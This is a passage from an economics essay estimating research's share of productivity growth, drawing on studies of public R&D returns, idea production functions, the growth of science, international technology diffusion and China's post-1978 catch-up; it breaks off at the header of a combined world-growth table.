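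This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between firms that do more research and firms that do less, but it relies heavily on one episode. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out the years around the start of the space race, the result is only marginally significant. Excluding NASA's budget leaves the main estimate at 0.11% but widens its plausible range from 0.09–0.15% to 0.08–0.20%. The estimate also depends on depreciation, rising to 0.18% with no depreciation and falling to 0.09% with twice the usual rate.

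Adding back the 46 excluded changes makes little difference to the result, so short-run economic conditions are probably not distorting it. A slower influence is harder to rule out. If Congress tends to fund fields already close to a breakthrough, some of the later gain would have happened anyway. The statistical controls can remove this effect only if stock prices or the other indicators already reflect the coming breakthrough.

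The findings conflict less than they first seem to with Sveikauskas's decision to leave out government research. He relied on studies in which government-financed research had little effect on measured productivity. At the height of the Cold War, businesses did most government-financed research, and much of it was for defense. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find no reliable gains from defense research.

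### Jones and Summers on the return to all research

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers avoid the problem of tracing individual benefits by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves one year's research budget, about 2.7% of GDP, but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. With growth of 1.8% a year, output per person in every future year is therefore 1.8% lower than it would have been.

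```
Benefit per dollar, at a 5% discount rate:  (1.8% / 5%) / 2.7% = $13.3
Yearly social return:                      1.8% / 2.7% = 67%
```

The calculation accounts for failed projects, duplicated work and gains that one firm takes from another, because it compares total spending with total growth. But it assumes that research produces all growth in output per person, so using the 67% return to estimate research's share of growth would only reproduce the 100% that Jones and Summers assumed.

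Several corrections lower the estimated return of 67%. It falls to 20% if benefits arrive after an average of 6.5 years, and to 11% if they take 20 years. New technology may also require new equipment, and adding net private investment of 4.0% of GDP to the cost lowers the return to 27%, even with no delay. In all of these cases each dollar still brings several dollars of benefits, so research looks like a good investment, but the size of the return depends heavily on what else growth requires.

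Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, compare the 67% with other estimates. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) used changes in tax incentives to estimate a 55% social return on private research. A weighted average of returns reproduces the total:

```
Private research:                0.54 × 55%  = 30%
Nondefense government research:  0.20 × 171% = 35%
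Defense research:                0.26 × 10%  = 3%
```

The parts add up to 67%, allowing for rounding, but only because the 10% return on defense research was chosen to make them do so. A low return is plausible for weapons work, much of which is secret. Still, the match is weak evidence for the individual estimates, particularly because the 67% total is based on the assumption that research produces all growth.

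The estimates for private and nondefense government research can give a rough total without that assumption. Business research capital averaged 6.3% of GDP after the war and rose by about 14% of GDP over roughly 74 years. With output growing by 3.4% a year, net additions to the stock averaged about 0.4% of GDP:

```
Increase in business stock:  6.3% × 3.4% + 14% / 74 = 0.4% of GDP
Business research:           55% × 0.4% = 0.2 points
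Government research:         0.3 points
Total:                       0.5 points
```

Higher productivity also induces investment, and multiplying by 1.5 to include it gives about three-quarters of a percentage point, or a third of the 2.2% yearly growth in productivity. That is more than Comin's upper bound but less than half of the 1.8 points that Jones and Summers attribute to research. The total leaves out defense research and relies on a single estimate of the return for each of the other two kinds, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

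### What research budgets miss

Many improvements come from people who are not paid to do research. Workers building a new aircraft get faster with practice, and users of a machine adapt it to their needs. Sveikauskas also lists better management, good industrial relations and the work of independent inventors among the hard-to-measure sources of technical progress.

These omissions affect the two methods differently. Jones and Summers credit research with all growth, so leaving out other sources makes research's return look too high. When the return is estimated from the effects of particular changes in research funding, gains from unrelated tinkering stay in the unexplained part of TFP growth, so research's estimated contribution can be right even though the list of causes is incomplete.

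Some of the missing activity also depends on research. Jones and Summers point out that workers can learn to build a new aircraft only after someone has designed it, so learning on the job is partly a delayed benefit of the design work. An idea someone has on the way to work may cost nothing, but turning it into a medical device or a computer program usually costs money.

Some of these costs are measurable. Venture capital, which funds many innovative new firms, has averaged less than 0.3% of US GDP since 1995. The US research survey excluded businesses with fewer than five employees until 2016, but those businesses spent only $4.8 billion on research that year. The gap is larger in a survey of 28 European countries, where research made up 55% of firms' innovation spending and most of the rest went to equipment, machinery and software. These figures exclude improvements that employees make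 during ordinary work, so they do not settle Hanson's claim that builders and users make most small improvements.

### Have returns to research fallen?

Average returns since the 1940s may be a poor guide to the return on research today. Two recent studies of US manufacturing reach opposite conclusions about the trend. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on firms from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the return on an additional dollar of research capital has doubled since the 1970s, at assumed depreciation rates from 10% to 30%.

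*The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) found that research had become less effective. TFP growth in manufacturing fell from about 1.3% a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–22, although research spending rose relative to output and employment. Lashkari and Pearce estimated how far research in one four-year period raised an industry's productivity in the next. The estimated effect is a third to a half smaller for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006 alone.

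Both findings could be correct, because a firm can profit from research at its rivals' expense. Ando and colleagues argue that products now become obsolete faster as rivals invest more in replacing them. Research therefore earns money for a shorter time, so firms need a higher yearly return to justify it. If a new product mainly takes sales from an older one, its maker may earn a high return while the industry gains little.

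Lashkari and Pearce's industry estimates are more relevant to a country's growth because they exclude gains that one firm makes at the expense of another in the same industry. But they omit benefits to other industries, and the years after 2007 contain too few four-year periods for a reliable separate estimate. The decline is also less clear in their firm-level data, where it shrinks once they control for changes that affected all firms at the same time. Manufacturing accounts for most private research in the United States but only part of the country's output, so neither study shows how the return to research has changed across the whole economy.

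## Estimating research's contribution from a model of how ideas are produced

A second way to estimate research's contribution starts from the number of researchers instead of research spending. It uses the idea production function, the central equation of semi-endogenous growth theory, which relates the growth of ideas to research effort.

The theory starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, but not the same machine. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. Output per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not on ideas per person, and that total depends on how many people are looking for them.

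### The idea production function

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021), an economist at Stanford University, uses these two equations:

```
Growth of ideas:    g(A) = R^λ × A^(–β)
Output per person:  Y/L  = A^σ × (1 – s)
```

Here A is only the stock of ideas, whereas in the growth-accounting equation it is all of TFP. R is the number of researchers, and s is research intensity.

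The parameter λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth of ideas. If λ is 0.5, growth rises by only 41%, because many of the new researchers repeat what others are doing.

The parameter β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. An idea in this model is a percentage improvement in productivity, so β determines how much more work each further 1% takes as the stock of ideas grows. Once that stock has doubled, the same team produces half as much growth if β is 1 and an eighth as much if β is 3.

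The last parameter, σ (sigma), converts ideas into output: 1% more ideas raise output per person by σ percent.

Ideas can grow steadily only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Taking logarithms of the first equation and following the change over time gives the required rate:

```
Growth of g(A) = λ × g(R) – β × g(A)
With steady idea growth, the left side is zero:
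g(A)   = (λ / β) × g(R)
g(Y/L) = σ × g(A) = (σλ / β) × g(R) = γ × g(R)
```

Ideas therefore grow at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of research effort. The number γ (gamma) combines the three parameters. With λ = 1, β = 3 and σ = 1, γ is one third, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to add 1% a year to output per person. Doubling the number of researchers once and keeping it there would eventually raise output per person by 26%, but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

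*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same kind of ratio for idea production functions in general, and notes that it is exact only while idea growth is constant. Even small departures from constant growth can change the estimate considerably. Suppose λ is 1, research effort grows by 3% a year, and ideas grow by 1%. If idea growth is steady, β is 3 and γ is a third. If idea growth is slipping from 1.0% to 0.9% over a decade, a change too small to see in yearly productivity figures, β is about 4 and γ is about a quarter.

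R also has to include researchers in every country whose ideas spread. Luxembourg grows partly because of discoveries made elsewhere, so comparing its growth with its own research effort alone would be a mistake. For the United States, the relevant researchers are those in the advanced economies as a group and, increasingly, those in China.

### Accounting for 2% growth per person

US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, which doubles it every 35 years. Jones divides that growth into the parts below. He measures capital against output, so his TFP figure of 1.3 points includes the investment that higher productivity induces. Excluding that investment, the figure would be about 0.9 with a capital share of a third.

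| Source of growth | Points a year | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 | Measured |
| Education | 0.5 | Measured schooling times an assumed return |
| Employment per person | 0.2 | Measured |
| TFP | 1.3 | Remainder: 2.0 – 0.5 – 0.2 |
| TFP: better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | Rough estimate taken from one study |
| TFP: ideas | 1.0 | Remainder: 1.3 – 0.3 |
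| Ideas: population growth | 0.3 | Imposed: γ of 1/3 times workforce growth of 1% |
| Ideas: rising research intensity | 0.7 | Remainder: 1.0 – 0.3 |

The first three rows are the best supported. Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade during the twentieth century, and Jones uses a return of 5% to 7% for each year of schooling. Employment rose from about 55% of the population to 62% as women took paid jobs.

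The 0.3 points for better allocation are much less certain. Misallocation, in which workers or capital are not where they would produce the most, lowers TFP. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, who graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952. The only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010.

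Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated that this change added 0.3 points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010, about a fifth of the total. They credit it with 40% of growth in income per person, but that figure includes the effect of more people working, which the table already counts under employment.

Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane, however, found that the allocation of resources in US manufacturing had worsened, although at least two thirds of the apparent decline may be measurement error. Jones therefore only "pencils in" the 0.3 points for better allocation. Ideas would account for 1.3 points instead of 1.0 if allocation had not improved at all, and for 0.7 if it had added twice as much.

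The split between population growth and research intensity is weaker still. The model requires that γ times the growth of research effort equal 1.0 point, but neither γ nor the true growth of research effort is known. Jones settles this by imposing a γ of one third and workforce growth of 1%. Research intensity must then have grown by 2% a year to make up the difference. Other values of γ fit the 1.0 point just as well:

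| γ | From population growth | From research intensity | Implied growth of research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 points | 0.75 points | 3% a year |
| 1/3 | 0.33 points | 0.67 points | 2% a year |
| 1/2 | 0.50 points | 0.50 points | 1% a year |
| 1 | 1.00 points | 0.00 points | 0% a year |

Data on research employment support the upper half of the table. The growth rates Jones reports imply that research employment grew an average of 2.9% a year in the United States between 1981 and 2018, and 3.6% in the OECD countries together. Adding China and Russia gives 3.1% for 1991–2018. Dividing 1.0 by these rates puts γ between 0.28 and 0.35. The check is rough because the employment data miss the first three decades of the period and count only people whose job is officially research.

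### What the model credits to research

The accounting lists population growth separately, but in this model it raises output per person only by supplying more researchers. Research's total contribution is therefore the full 1.0 percentage point, half of the growth in US output per person, whatever the value of γ.

That result is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The idea production function only has a term for ideas from researchers, so the accounting credits research with the entire remainder, including measurement errors and improvements made by ordinary workers.

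One could argue that R should include everyone who looks for new ideas. Jones suspects that the statistics undercount research effort, and says that the work of starting a firm should arguably count as research. A wider definition makes the assumption more plausible, but the 1.0 point is then an estimate for more than institutionalized research. For paid research alone, the figure is better treated as an upper limit, subject to the uncertainty about misallocation. The rough estimate from research budgets, about three quarters of a point, does not depend on this assumption.

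The accounting also distinguishes what raised growth in the past from what could sustain it. Neither schooling nor research intensity can rise forever. Once schooling, research intensity, employment and misallocation all level off, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain. Output per person would then take more than 200 years to double, instead of 35. If the number of researchers shrank steadily, even that growth would fade, and the stock of ideas would approach an upper limit.

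Research is still far from limits of this kind. According to OECD figures that Jones cites, fewer than 10 million people, or one or two in every thousand worldwide, work full-time as researchers. But research employment in the United States grew by only 2.1% a year after 2003, down from 3.4% before, and the slowdown in the OECD was nearly as large. If those rates lasted, growth in output per person would, under the model, eventually slow by about the same proportion.

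### An earlier estimate for output per hour

An earlier version of the accounting gives research a much larger role. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) explain growth in US output per hour from 1950 to 2007, which was also about 2% a year.

| Points a year | Output per person, since the 1950s | Output per hour, 1950–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Education or labor quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
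| Employment per person | 0.2 | Does not apply |
| Better allocation | 0.3 | Not separated |
| Rising research intensity | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total from ideas | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Three differences account for the 0.6-point gap in the bottom row. The allowance for misallocation accounts for 0.3 points. Fernald and Jones leave it out, so they credit any gain from better use of talent to ideas. Another 0.2 points come from measuring output per hour, which a rise in the number of people working does not directly increase. The last 0.1 comes from a different index of workers' skills.

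Fernald and Jones calculate γ instead of imposing it. They divide the annual growth rate of ideas, 1.61%, by that of research effort in the advanced countries, 4.2%, which gives 0.38. Subtracting 0.3 points from the growth rate of ideas to account for better allocation would lower γ to 0.31, close to the one third that Jones later adopted. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how strongly ideas respond to research, but they differ on how much of TFP to count as ideas, which changes research's share of US growth from about half to about four fifths.

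Both calculations also describe only the economy's past. Fernald and Jones point out that assuming ideas get harder to find at a constant rate simplifies the mathematics, but this pattern need not continue. Ideas could become easier to find at some point, arrive in waves after major inventions, or run out.

### Does steady growth need more and more researchers?

In the first models of growth through research, by Paul Romer and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. A constant number of researchers can therefore keep output per person growing at a constant rate forever. In these models, which economists call fully endogenous, a larger research workforce permanently raises the growth rate.

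The US record does not fit that prediction. Research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been stable or has declined. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the same pattern in individual technologies. Transistor density on computer chips grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, doubling every two years in line with Moore's Law. By the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. If β were zero and λ were 1, that increase in research effort should have made the growth rate 18 times as high.

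The value of β follows from the steady-growth formula. An 18-fold rise in research effort over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, and dividing 7% by 35% gives a β of 0.2. Jones reports a value of about 3 for the economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Ideas for improving chips have therefore become harder to find unusually slowly. Research effort still rose dramatically because chips progressed so fast that the difficulty built up over many doublings.

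Later fully endogenous models avoid the conflict with the US total by dividing research among products. If the population and the number of products both double, research per product stays the same, and each product keeps improving at its old rate. Total research can then rise without speeding up growth. The studies of chips, crops and medical treatments are evidence against this version, because they find that the same percentage gain takes increasing effort within narrow lines of work. A defender could still say that corn or cancer treatment contains many products, but that reply is weaker for computer chips.

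*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) questions what the falling growth per researcher means. It follows the patents of all patenting US firms over 45 years. On average, patents per unit of research spending rose, and patents responded to additional research at least as strongly as before. The link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in labor productivity also held fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined.

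The amount of knowledge in a patent can vary, and firms may have learned to file more patents for the same discovery. The steady link with productivity is evidence against that explanation. In any case, the semi-endogenous equation defines ideas by their effect on productivity, so β can be positive even if each patent takes less research to produce. The findings are stronger evidence against the assumption that research produces all idea growth. If firms' growth slowed because something other than patented invention weakened, the remainder in the earlier decades included growth from that source, which the model wrongly attributes to researchers.

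In both the semi-endogenous and fully endogenous models, the growth of ideas comes from research, so choosing between them would not settle that question. The main difference is that if research effort stopped growing, growth in output per person would fade in the semi-endogenous model but continue in the fully endogenous one.

### Did science set the economy's pace?

Hanson looked for the cause of the industrial growth mode among activities that were already growing at its rate before that mode was large enough to affect world product. Scientific journals seemed to fit, because their number had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. Hanson suggested, "though only weakly," that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, and that published papers might be close to its basic unit.

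His figures come from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) puts the doubling time of scientific literature and manpower at 10 to 15 years over nearly three centuries. He also offers a reason for science to grow at its own rate. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and it takes about 12 citations to make a new paper, so the literature should grow by about a twelfth, or 8%, each year. That is faster than the 5% growth in journals that Price gives in *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, but it would help explain how journals could multiply quickly in a slow-growing economy.

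The timing is the best evidence for the conjecture. If journals had reached a 15-year doubling only after the economy did, their growth could hardly have determined the economy's growth rate. But the idea production function does not predict that the two rates will match. On Fernald and Jones's figures, research effort doubles in about 16 years, while the idea-driven part of output per person takes about 43 years. Equal rates would require a γ of 1, and the estimates are all below 0.4. If the world economy doubles in 15 years and ideas add 1.6% a year, another 3 percentage points of annual growth must come from elsewhere, such as a larger workforce.

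Economic growth can also cause science to grow. If governments and firms always spent the same share of income on research, research spending would grow exactly as fast as the economy even if the research produced nothing useful. This cannot explain why the number of journals grew much faster than output in the eighteenth century, but it could explain a match between the growth rates of science and the economy in the twentieth.

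Newer data show less regularity than Price saw. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases of publications and fitted a curve to the total number published up to each year.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–81 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
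| Single rate for the whole period | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

Publications and world output both grew faster after the Second World War than in the decades before it, as the conjecture would suggest. After 1973, the doubling time of world output lengthened from 14.5 years to 23, while the fitted growth of publications stayed at 5.08% a year. However, a cumulative count is slow to show a change in growth. In an earlier study, Bornmann and Mutz used one database, the Web of Science, and found that publications grew only 2.96% a year from 1980 to 2012. At that rate they double about every 24 years, which is close to the doubling time of world output after 1973.

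There are so many measures of scientific growth that it is easy to find one that matches some period of economic growth, so a match means little. Hanson lists "important" discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and the number of US engineers, which doubled every 10. Price found that about half of the scientific literature comes from a core of authors or journals whose number is roughly the square root of the total. If the total doubles every 15 years, this core doubles every 30.

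Britain has records long enough to compare the growth of science and economic output within one country. Bornmann and colleagues find that British scientific publications have grown by 4.97% a year since 1780, while British GDP has grown by 3.05% a year since 1700. The GDP figure includes inflation, so real GDP grew even more slowly.

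## Tracing growth in follower economies to research done abroad

Follower economies caught up largely by using methods that people in richer countries had developed, often decades earlier. South Korea could not have built an electronics industry without the transistor, so its growth depended on foreign research. But other poor countries also had access to the transistor, and most did not grow as South Korea did. To decide how much catch-up growth to credit to research, we therefore need evidence on how much foreign research raises productivity and why countries began to use it when they did.

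### How methods cross borders

Keller's *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), a survey of the evidence, covers most of the channels and measures below.

| Channel | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Imported machines and parts | Trading partners' research, weighted by their share of imports | Knowledge gained without buying anything |
| Foreign investment | Foreign-owned firms' share of employment in an industry | Whether local firms learned from them |
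| Licensing | Royalties paid abroad | Methods used without payment |
| Migration and visits | Numbers of people who move, or communication between countries | What people learned |
| Copying | Citations of foreign patents | Copying by firms that never file patents |

Royalties are the easiest to count, but many economists believe that most technology spreads without payment. Adopting a method still costs money, often for training and visits, because nobody can write down everything a skilled engineer knows. David Teece found that when multinational firms transferred technology to their own subsidiaries, the transfer accounted for almost 20% of the project's cost on average. Official research statistics mostly cover work on new products and methods, not the effort of adopting existing ones, so they understate what followers contribute to their own catch-up.

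The evidence on foreign investment and exporting is mixed. Brian Aitken and Ann Harrison found that Venezuelan plants did worse where foreign firms had a larger presence, perhaps because of the added competition. Keller and Stephen Yeaple credit foreign investment with about 11% of productivity growth in US manufacturing, but that estimate is for learning in a frontier economy. Case studies of East Asia report that exporters learned from foreign customers. Yet a study of plants in Colombia, Mexico and Morocco found no clear gain from exporting, which suggests that productive firms were simply more likely to export.

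### Does imported research raise productivity?

The best-known estimates come from a 1995 study by David Coe and Elhanan Helpman of 22 mostly rich countries. They measured each country's access to foreign research by averaging its trading partners' research stocks, weighted by import shares. If a country buys 70% of its imports from a partner with a research stock of 100 and 30% from one with a stock of 20, its foreign stock is 76. With the shares reversed, it is 44. They then estimated this equation:

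```
ln(TFP) = constant + a × ln(domestic research) + b × ln(foreign research)
```

The coefficients a and b give the percentage rise in TFP that goes with 1% more research.

| | Domestic research (a) | Foreign research (b) | Foreign share of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven largest rich economies | 0.23 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Smaller rich economies | 0.08 | 0.12 | 60% |

The last column gives the foreign share of research-driven growth only if the domestic and foreign research stocks grow at the same rate. If a small country's own stock grows by 6% a year and the foreign stock by 3%, they contribute 0.48 and 0.36 percentage points to growth, and the foreign share falls to 43%.

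These estimates are weak evidence that trade carries the knowledge. When Keller replaced the actual import shares with random ones, the equation fitted about as well. Adding a general time trend also cut the coefficient on foreign research by about 60%, so the relationship may largely reflect the fact that both series were rising. Bin Xu and Jianmao Wang got a better fit by counting only imports of capital goods, as one would expect if machines carry technology.

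Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2009), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, confirmed the main results after controlling for human capital. They also found that a country's gain from research, including research done abroad, varies with its legal tradition and patent protection.

### Whose research drives whose growth

Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used a full model of the world economy instead of a single equation. In their model, research produces ideas of random quality, and each idea reaches other countries after a random delay. A country adopts an idea only if the idea is better than the method it already uses. They fitted the model to data from the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

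Domestic research accounts for about 60% of productivity growth in the United States, 35% in Japan and 11% to 16% in the three European countries. *International technology diffusion* (1999), the main account of this work, attributes at least two-thirds of growth in every country in the sample to the United States and Japan combined. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994) had estimated that about half of US productivity growth came from foreign technology, although US inventors earned 98% of their revenue at home.

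Foreign research is about two-thirds as potent as domestic research in the model, even though ideas take an average of 11 years to cross a border and only about three weeks to spread at home. (Eaton and Kortum fixed the domestic speed in advance.) Delay matters less than one might expect because a steady stream of ideas still arrives, only later:

```
Weight of a country's research = diffusion rate / (diffusion rate + growth of the stock of ideas)
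```

The 11-year delay corresponds to a diffusion rate of 8.8% a year. If the stock of ideas grows by 4.4% a year, the weight is two-thirds.

Keller concludes that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. That figure is an extrapolation. It fits his estimates for nine smaller rich countries, where domestic research supplied about 10%, but there are few comparable data on poor countries' own investments in technology. He also finds that the effect of foreign technology halves with every 1,200 kilometers of distance. If that rate held at all distances, a country 12,000 kilometers away would get about a thousandth of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's high income.

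The split between domestic and foreign research does not show how much growth came from research overall. Eaton and Kortum's model assumes that productivity growth comes from research, so it does not separately account for reforms that let firms use old ideas better.

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (2005), in *Externalities and Growth*, make the strongest claim for foreign knowledge. Their model implies that most income above subsistence exists only because knowledge spreads between countries. They start from the fact that many countries have similar long-run growth rates despite investing very different shares of income in equipment, schooling and research, which would be difficult to explain if each country relied on its own ideas. In the same model, modest barriers to adopting technology are enough to produce realistic income gaps. But their claim concerns the level of a country's income,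 not when it starts to grow.

### The worldwide effect of US research budgets

*The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, provides better evidence of cause. It uses the changes in US research appropriations that Fieldhouse and Mertens had judged unrelated to short-run economic conditions, and estimates how TFP in other countries moves in each of the next 15 years. The estimates control for much the same US indicators as Fieldhouse and Mertens's study, as well as US productivity, permanent differences between countries, and each country's recent TFP and growth.

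Congress rarely sets research budgets in response to recessions abroad, so that source of bias is smaller than in a study of the United States alone. But Congress may still fund fields that are already close to a breakthrough, which would also bias the results.

The panel covers 69 countries from 1980 to 2019. It leaves out oil exporters, former Soviet-bloc economies, and countries that went through economic collapse or long civil wars. The next table shows what follows an increase in appropriations equal to 1% of the corresponding stock of federal research capital.

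| Type of US research | TFP in countries in the OECD by 1980 | TFP in countries that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Nondefense | Up 0.7% after 7 years, then fades | Little change for 9 years, then up 1.0% by year 15 |
| Defense | Flat for 10 years, then slightly down | Up 0.8% after 10 years, then fades |
| Both combined | Up 0.5–0.7% after 6 to 7 years, then fades | Up 1.8% after 12 to 13 years |

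The combined increase has larger effects partly because 1% of the total stock is more money. This increase raises TFP for all 69 countries together by about 1.0% after 12 years.

To compare these gains with those in the United States, De Souza and colleagues weight them by GDP and discount later years by 7% a year. Worldwide gains from nondefense research are 1.8 to 2.2 times the US gains, depending on which years' GDP they use as weights, so the United States receives roughly half of the benefit. Multiplying the earlier estimate of a 140–210% US return by this ratio implies a worldwide return of about 250–460%.

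The evidence is less precise than it would be with 69 independent experiments, because every country is exposed to the same US budget change in the same year. A general boom in poorer economies in the 2000s could look like a delayed effect of research budgets in the 1990s, and the confidence intervals do not account for shocks that hit many countries at once. Dropping any one country barely changes the results, which rules out a single outlier as the explanation but not a common shock. Estimates are fairly stable across overlapping 30-year periods.

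The largest gains went to countries with little research of their own. This seems to conflict with Keller's evidence that schooling and domestic research help countries absorb foreign technology. De Souza and colleagues suggest that poorer countries gain by importing better machines and by skipping older equipment, as when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. They also find that US research encourages research by foreign firms instead of displacing it. In 23 OECD countries, private research capital was about 1.2% higher 11 years after the nondefense increase.

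These results show that new research at the frontier can speed up growth elsewhere about a decade later. They provide much less evidence about catch-up using older methods, since each budget change adds new technology to a large existing stock. The study also leaves out collapsed and transition economies, which include many of the cases where politics affected growth most.

### How long technologies take to arrive

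Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

For each technology, such as telephone lines, they compare curves of its use over time across countries. If a country's curve has the usual shape but starts later, the technology arrived late, and if the curve runs lower, the country uses the technology less intensively. They adjust for the greater demand in richer countries.

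Over the past two centuries, the dates at which new technologies arrive in different countries have converged, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries widens 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual 3.9-fold increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged.

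More recent work points to faster diffusion. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied the method to 31 technologies, including digital ones. The average delay fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be an artifact, because no technology invented after 2000 has existed long enough to show a 50-year delay. Developing economies still use the technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap is starting to narrow for the newest ones.

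For a typical technology, differences in use between countries shrink by about 4% a year, according to Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. At that rate, a gap halves in 17 years. So a country may take decades to get most of the benefit of a method after it arrives.

### The case for reform, and China after 1978

If useful methods were available for decades before a country grew, their invention cannot explain why growth began when it did. Economists who emphasize reform explain the timing by changes inside the country, such as secure property, schooling, openness to trade, investment and political order. Xu, for example, found that countries needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit much from US multinationals. Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar note that productivity gaps may also come from using known methods inefficiently, as when credit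 goes to the wrong firms. Nobody has established how much of the gap such inefficiency explains.

The reform explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight. Most governments change some policy every few years, so an economist can usually find a reform shortly before a boom. China after 1978 is a better test because the policy change was large and its date is clear. China's leaders began to return farming decisions to households, allow more private business and open the country to foreign trade and investment.

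After 1978, China's output per person grew nearly three times as fast as before. Research at the frontier did not speed up to match, and US TFP growth slowed. China had not suddenly fallen further behind the United States, either. Before 1978, South Korea and Taiwan had already grown about as fast as China later did, with much the same foreign technology to draw on.

China's own research came too late to explain the start of its fast growth, which began more than two decades before 2001. According to IPWatchdog's *WIPO Report Highlights Importance of Patenting to Improve Tech Capabilities* (2024), which summarizes a study by the UN's intellectual property agency, China specialized in 16% of technological capabilities in 2001–04 and 94% in 2017–20.

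Domestic change is therefore the best explanation for the timing of China's takeoff. The case cannot show which reform mattered most, because several happened at around the same time and built on earlier schooling and investment. Research became more important as growth continued, because Chinese factories began to make and use products, such as mobile phones, that hardly existed in 1978.

### Why "necessary" and "set the timing" are different claims

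The catch-up equation used earlier to illustrate Lucas's model shows how research can be necessary for growth without determining when growth starts. Suppose the frontier grows by 2% a year, entirely because of research, and a follower has a fifteenth of the frontier's income. The follower only keeps pace with the frontier until it reforms, and then it begins to catch up.

| Assumption | Follower's initial growth |
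|---|---|
| Reform, and research abroad continues | 8.8% |
| Reform, but research abroad stops that year | 6.8% |
| Reform, but research abroad stopped 20 years earlier | 5.8% |
| Reform, but the frontier never moved ahead | 0% |
| No reform, and research abroad continues | 2.0% |

If research had never moved the frontier ahead, the follower would lose all 8.8 points of growth. Without reform, it would lose 6.8 points. These losses add up to 15.6 points, more than the total growth, because fast growth needed both research and reform. If research gets credit for all the growth that would disappear without it, then by the same reasoning reform gets credit for most of that growth too.

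In this example, the reform determines when growth speeds up, raising it from 2.0% to 8.8% while research abroad continues at its usual pace. The last 20 years of research before the reform raise the follower's initial growth by only one percentage point, from 5.8% to 6.8%. The follower depends mainly on the much larger stock of older ideas.

Some of those ideas also predate institutionalized research. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post on Comin and Mestieri's paper, cites an average adoption lag of 130 years for spinning machinery, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1779. A country with that lag adopted the machinery in 1909, catching up with a method invented before firms had research laboratories.

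## Adding up research's share of world growth

World output grew by 4.0% a year from 1960 to 2000 in the 84 countries that Bosworth and Collins studied, doubling every 17.7 years. Estimating research's share of that growth fairly requires a rule for which gains to credit to research. Depending on the rule, the share could be 3%, 35% or more.

The estimates of research's contribution come from the United States, so applying them to the world is an approximation. It is reasonable for rich countries. Industrial countries have 67% of the weight in Bosworth and Collins's world averages, and their TFP grew by 1.0% a year, close to the world's 0.9%. The approximation is much weaker for Latin America, where TFP grew by 0.2% a year, and for Africa, where it fell by 0.1% a year. If new ideas added 1.0 point a year to growth in industrial countries and half as much elsewhere, the world figure would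 be about 0.8 points rather than 1.0.

### The combined table

The table measures capital relative to output, as Jones does, so TFP growth includes the growth from the investment it induced. Indented rows are parts of the row above them.

| Component of world growth, 1960–2000 | Points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
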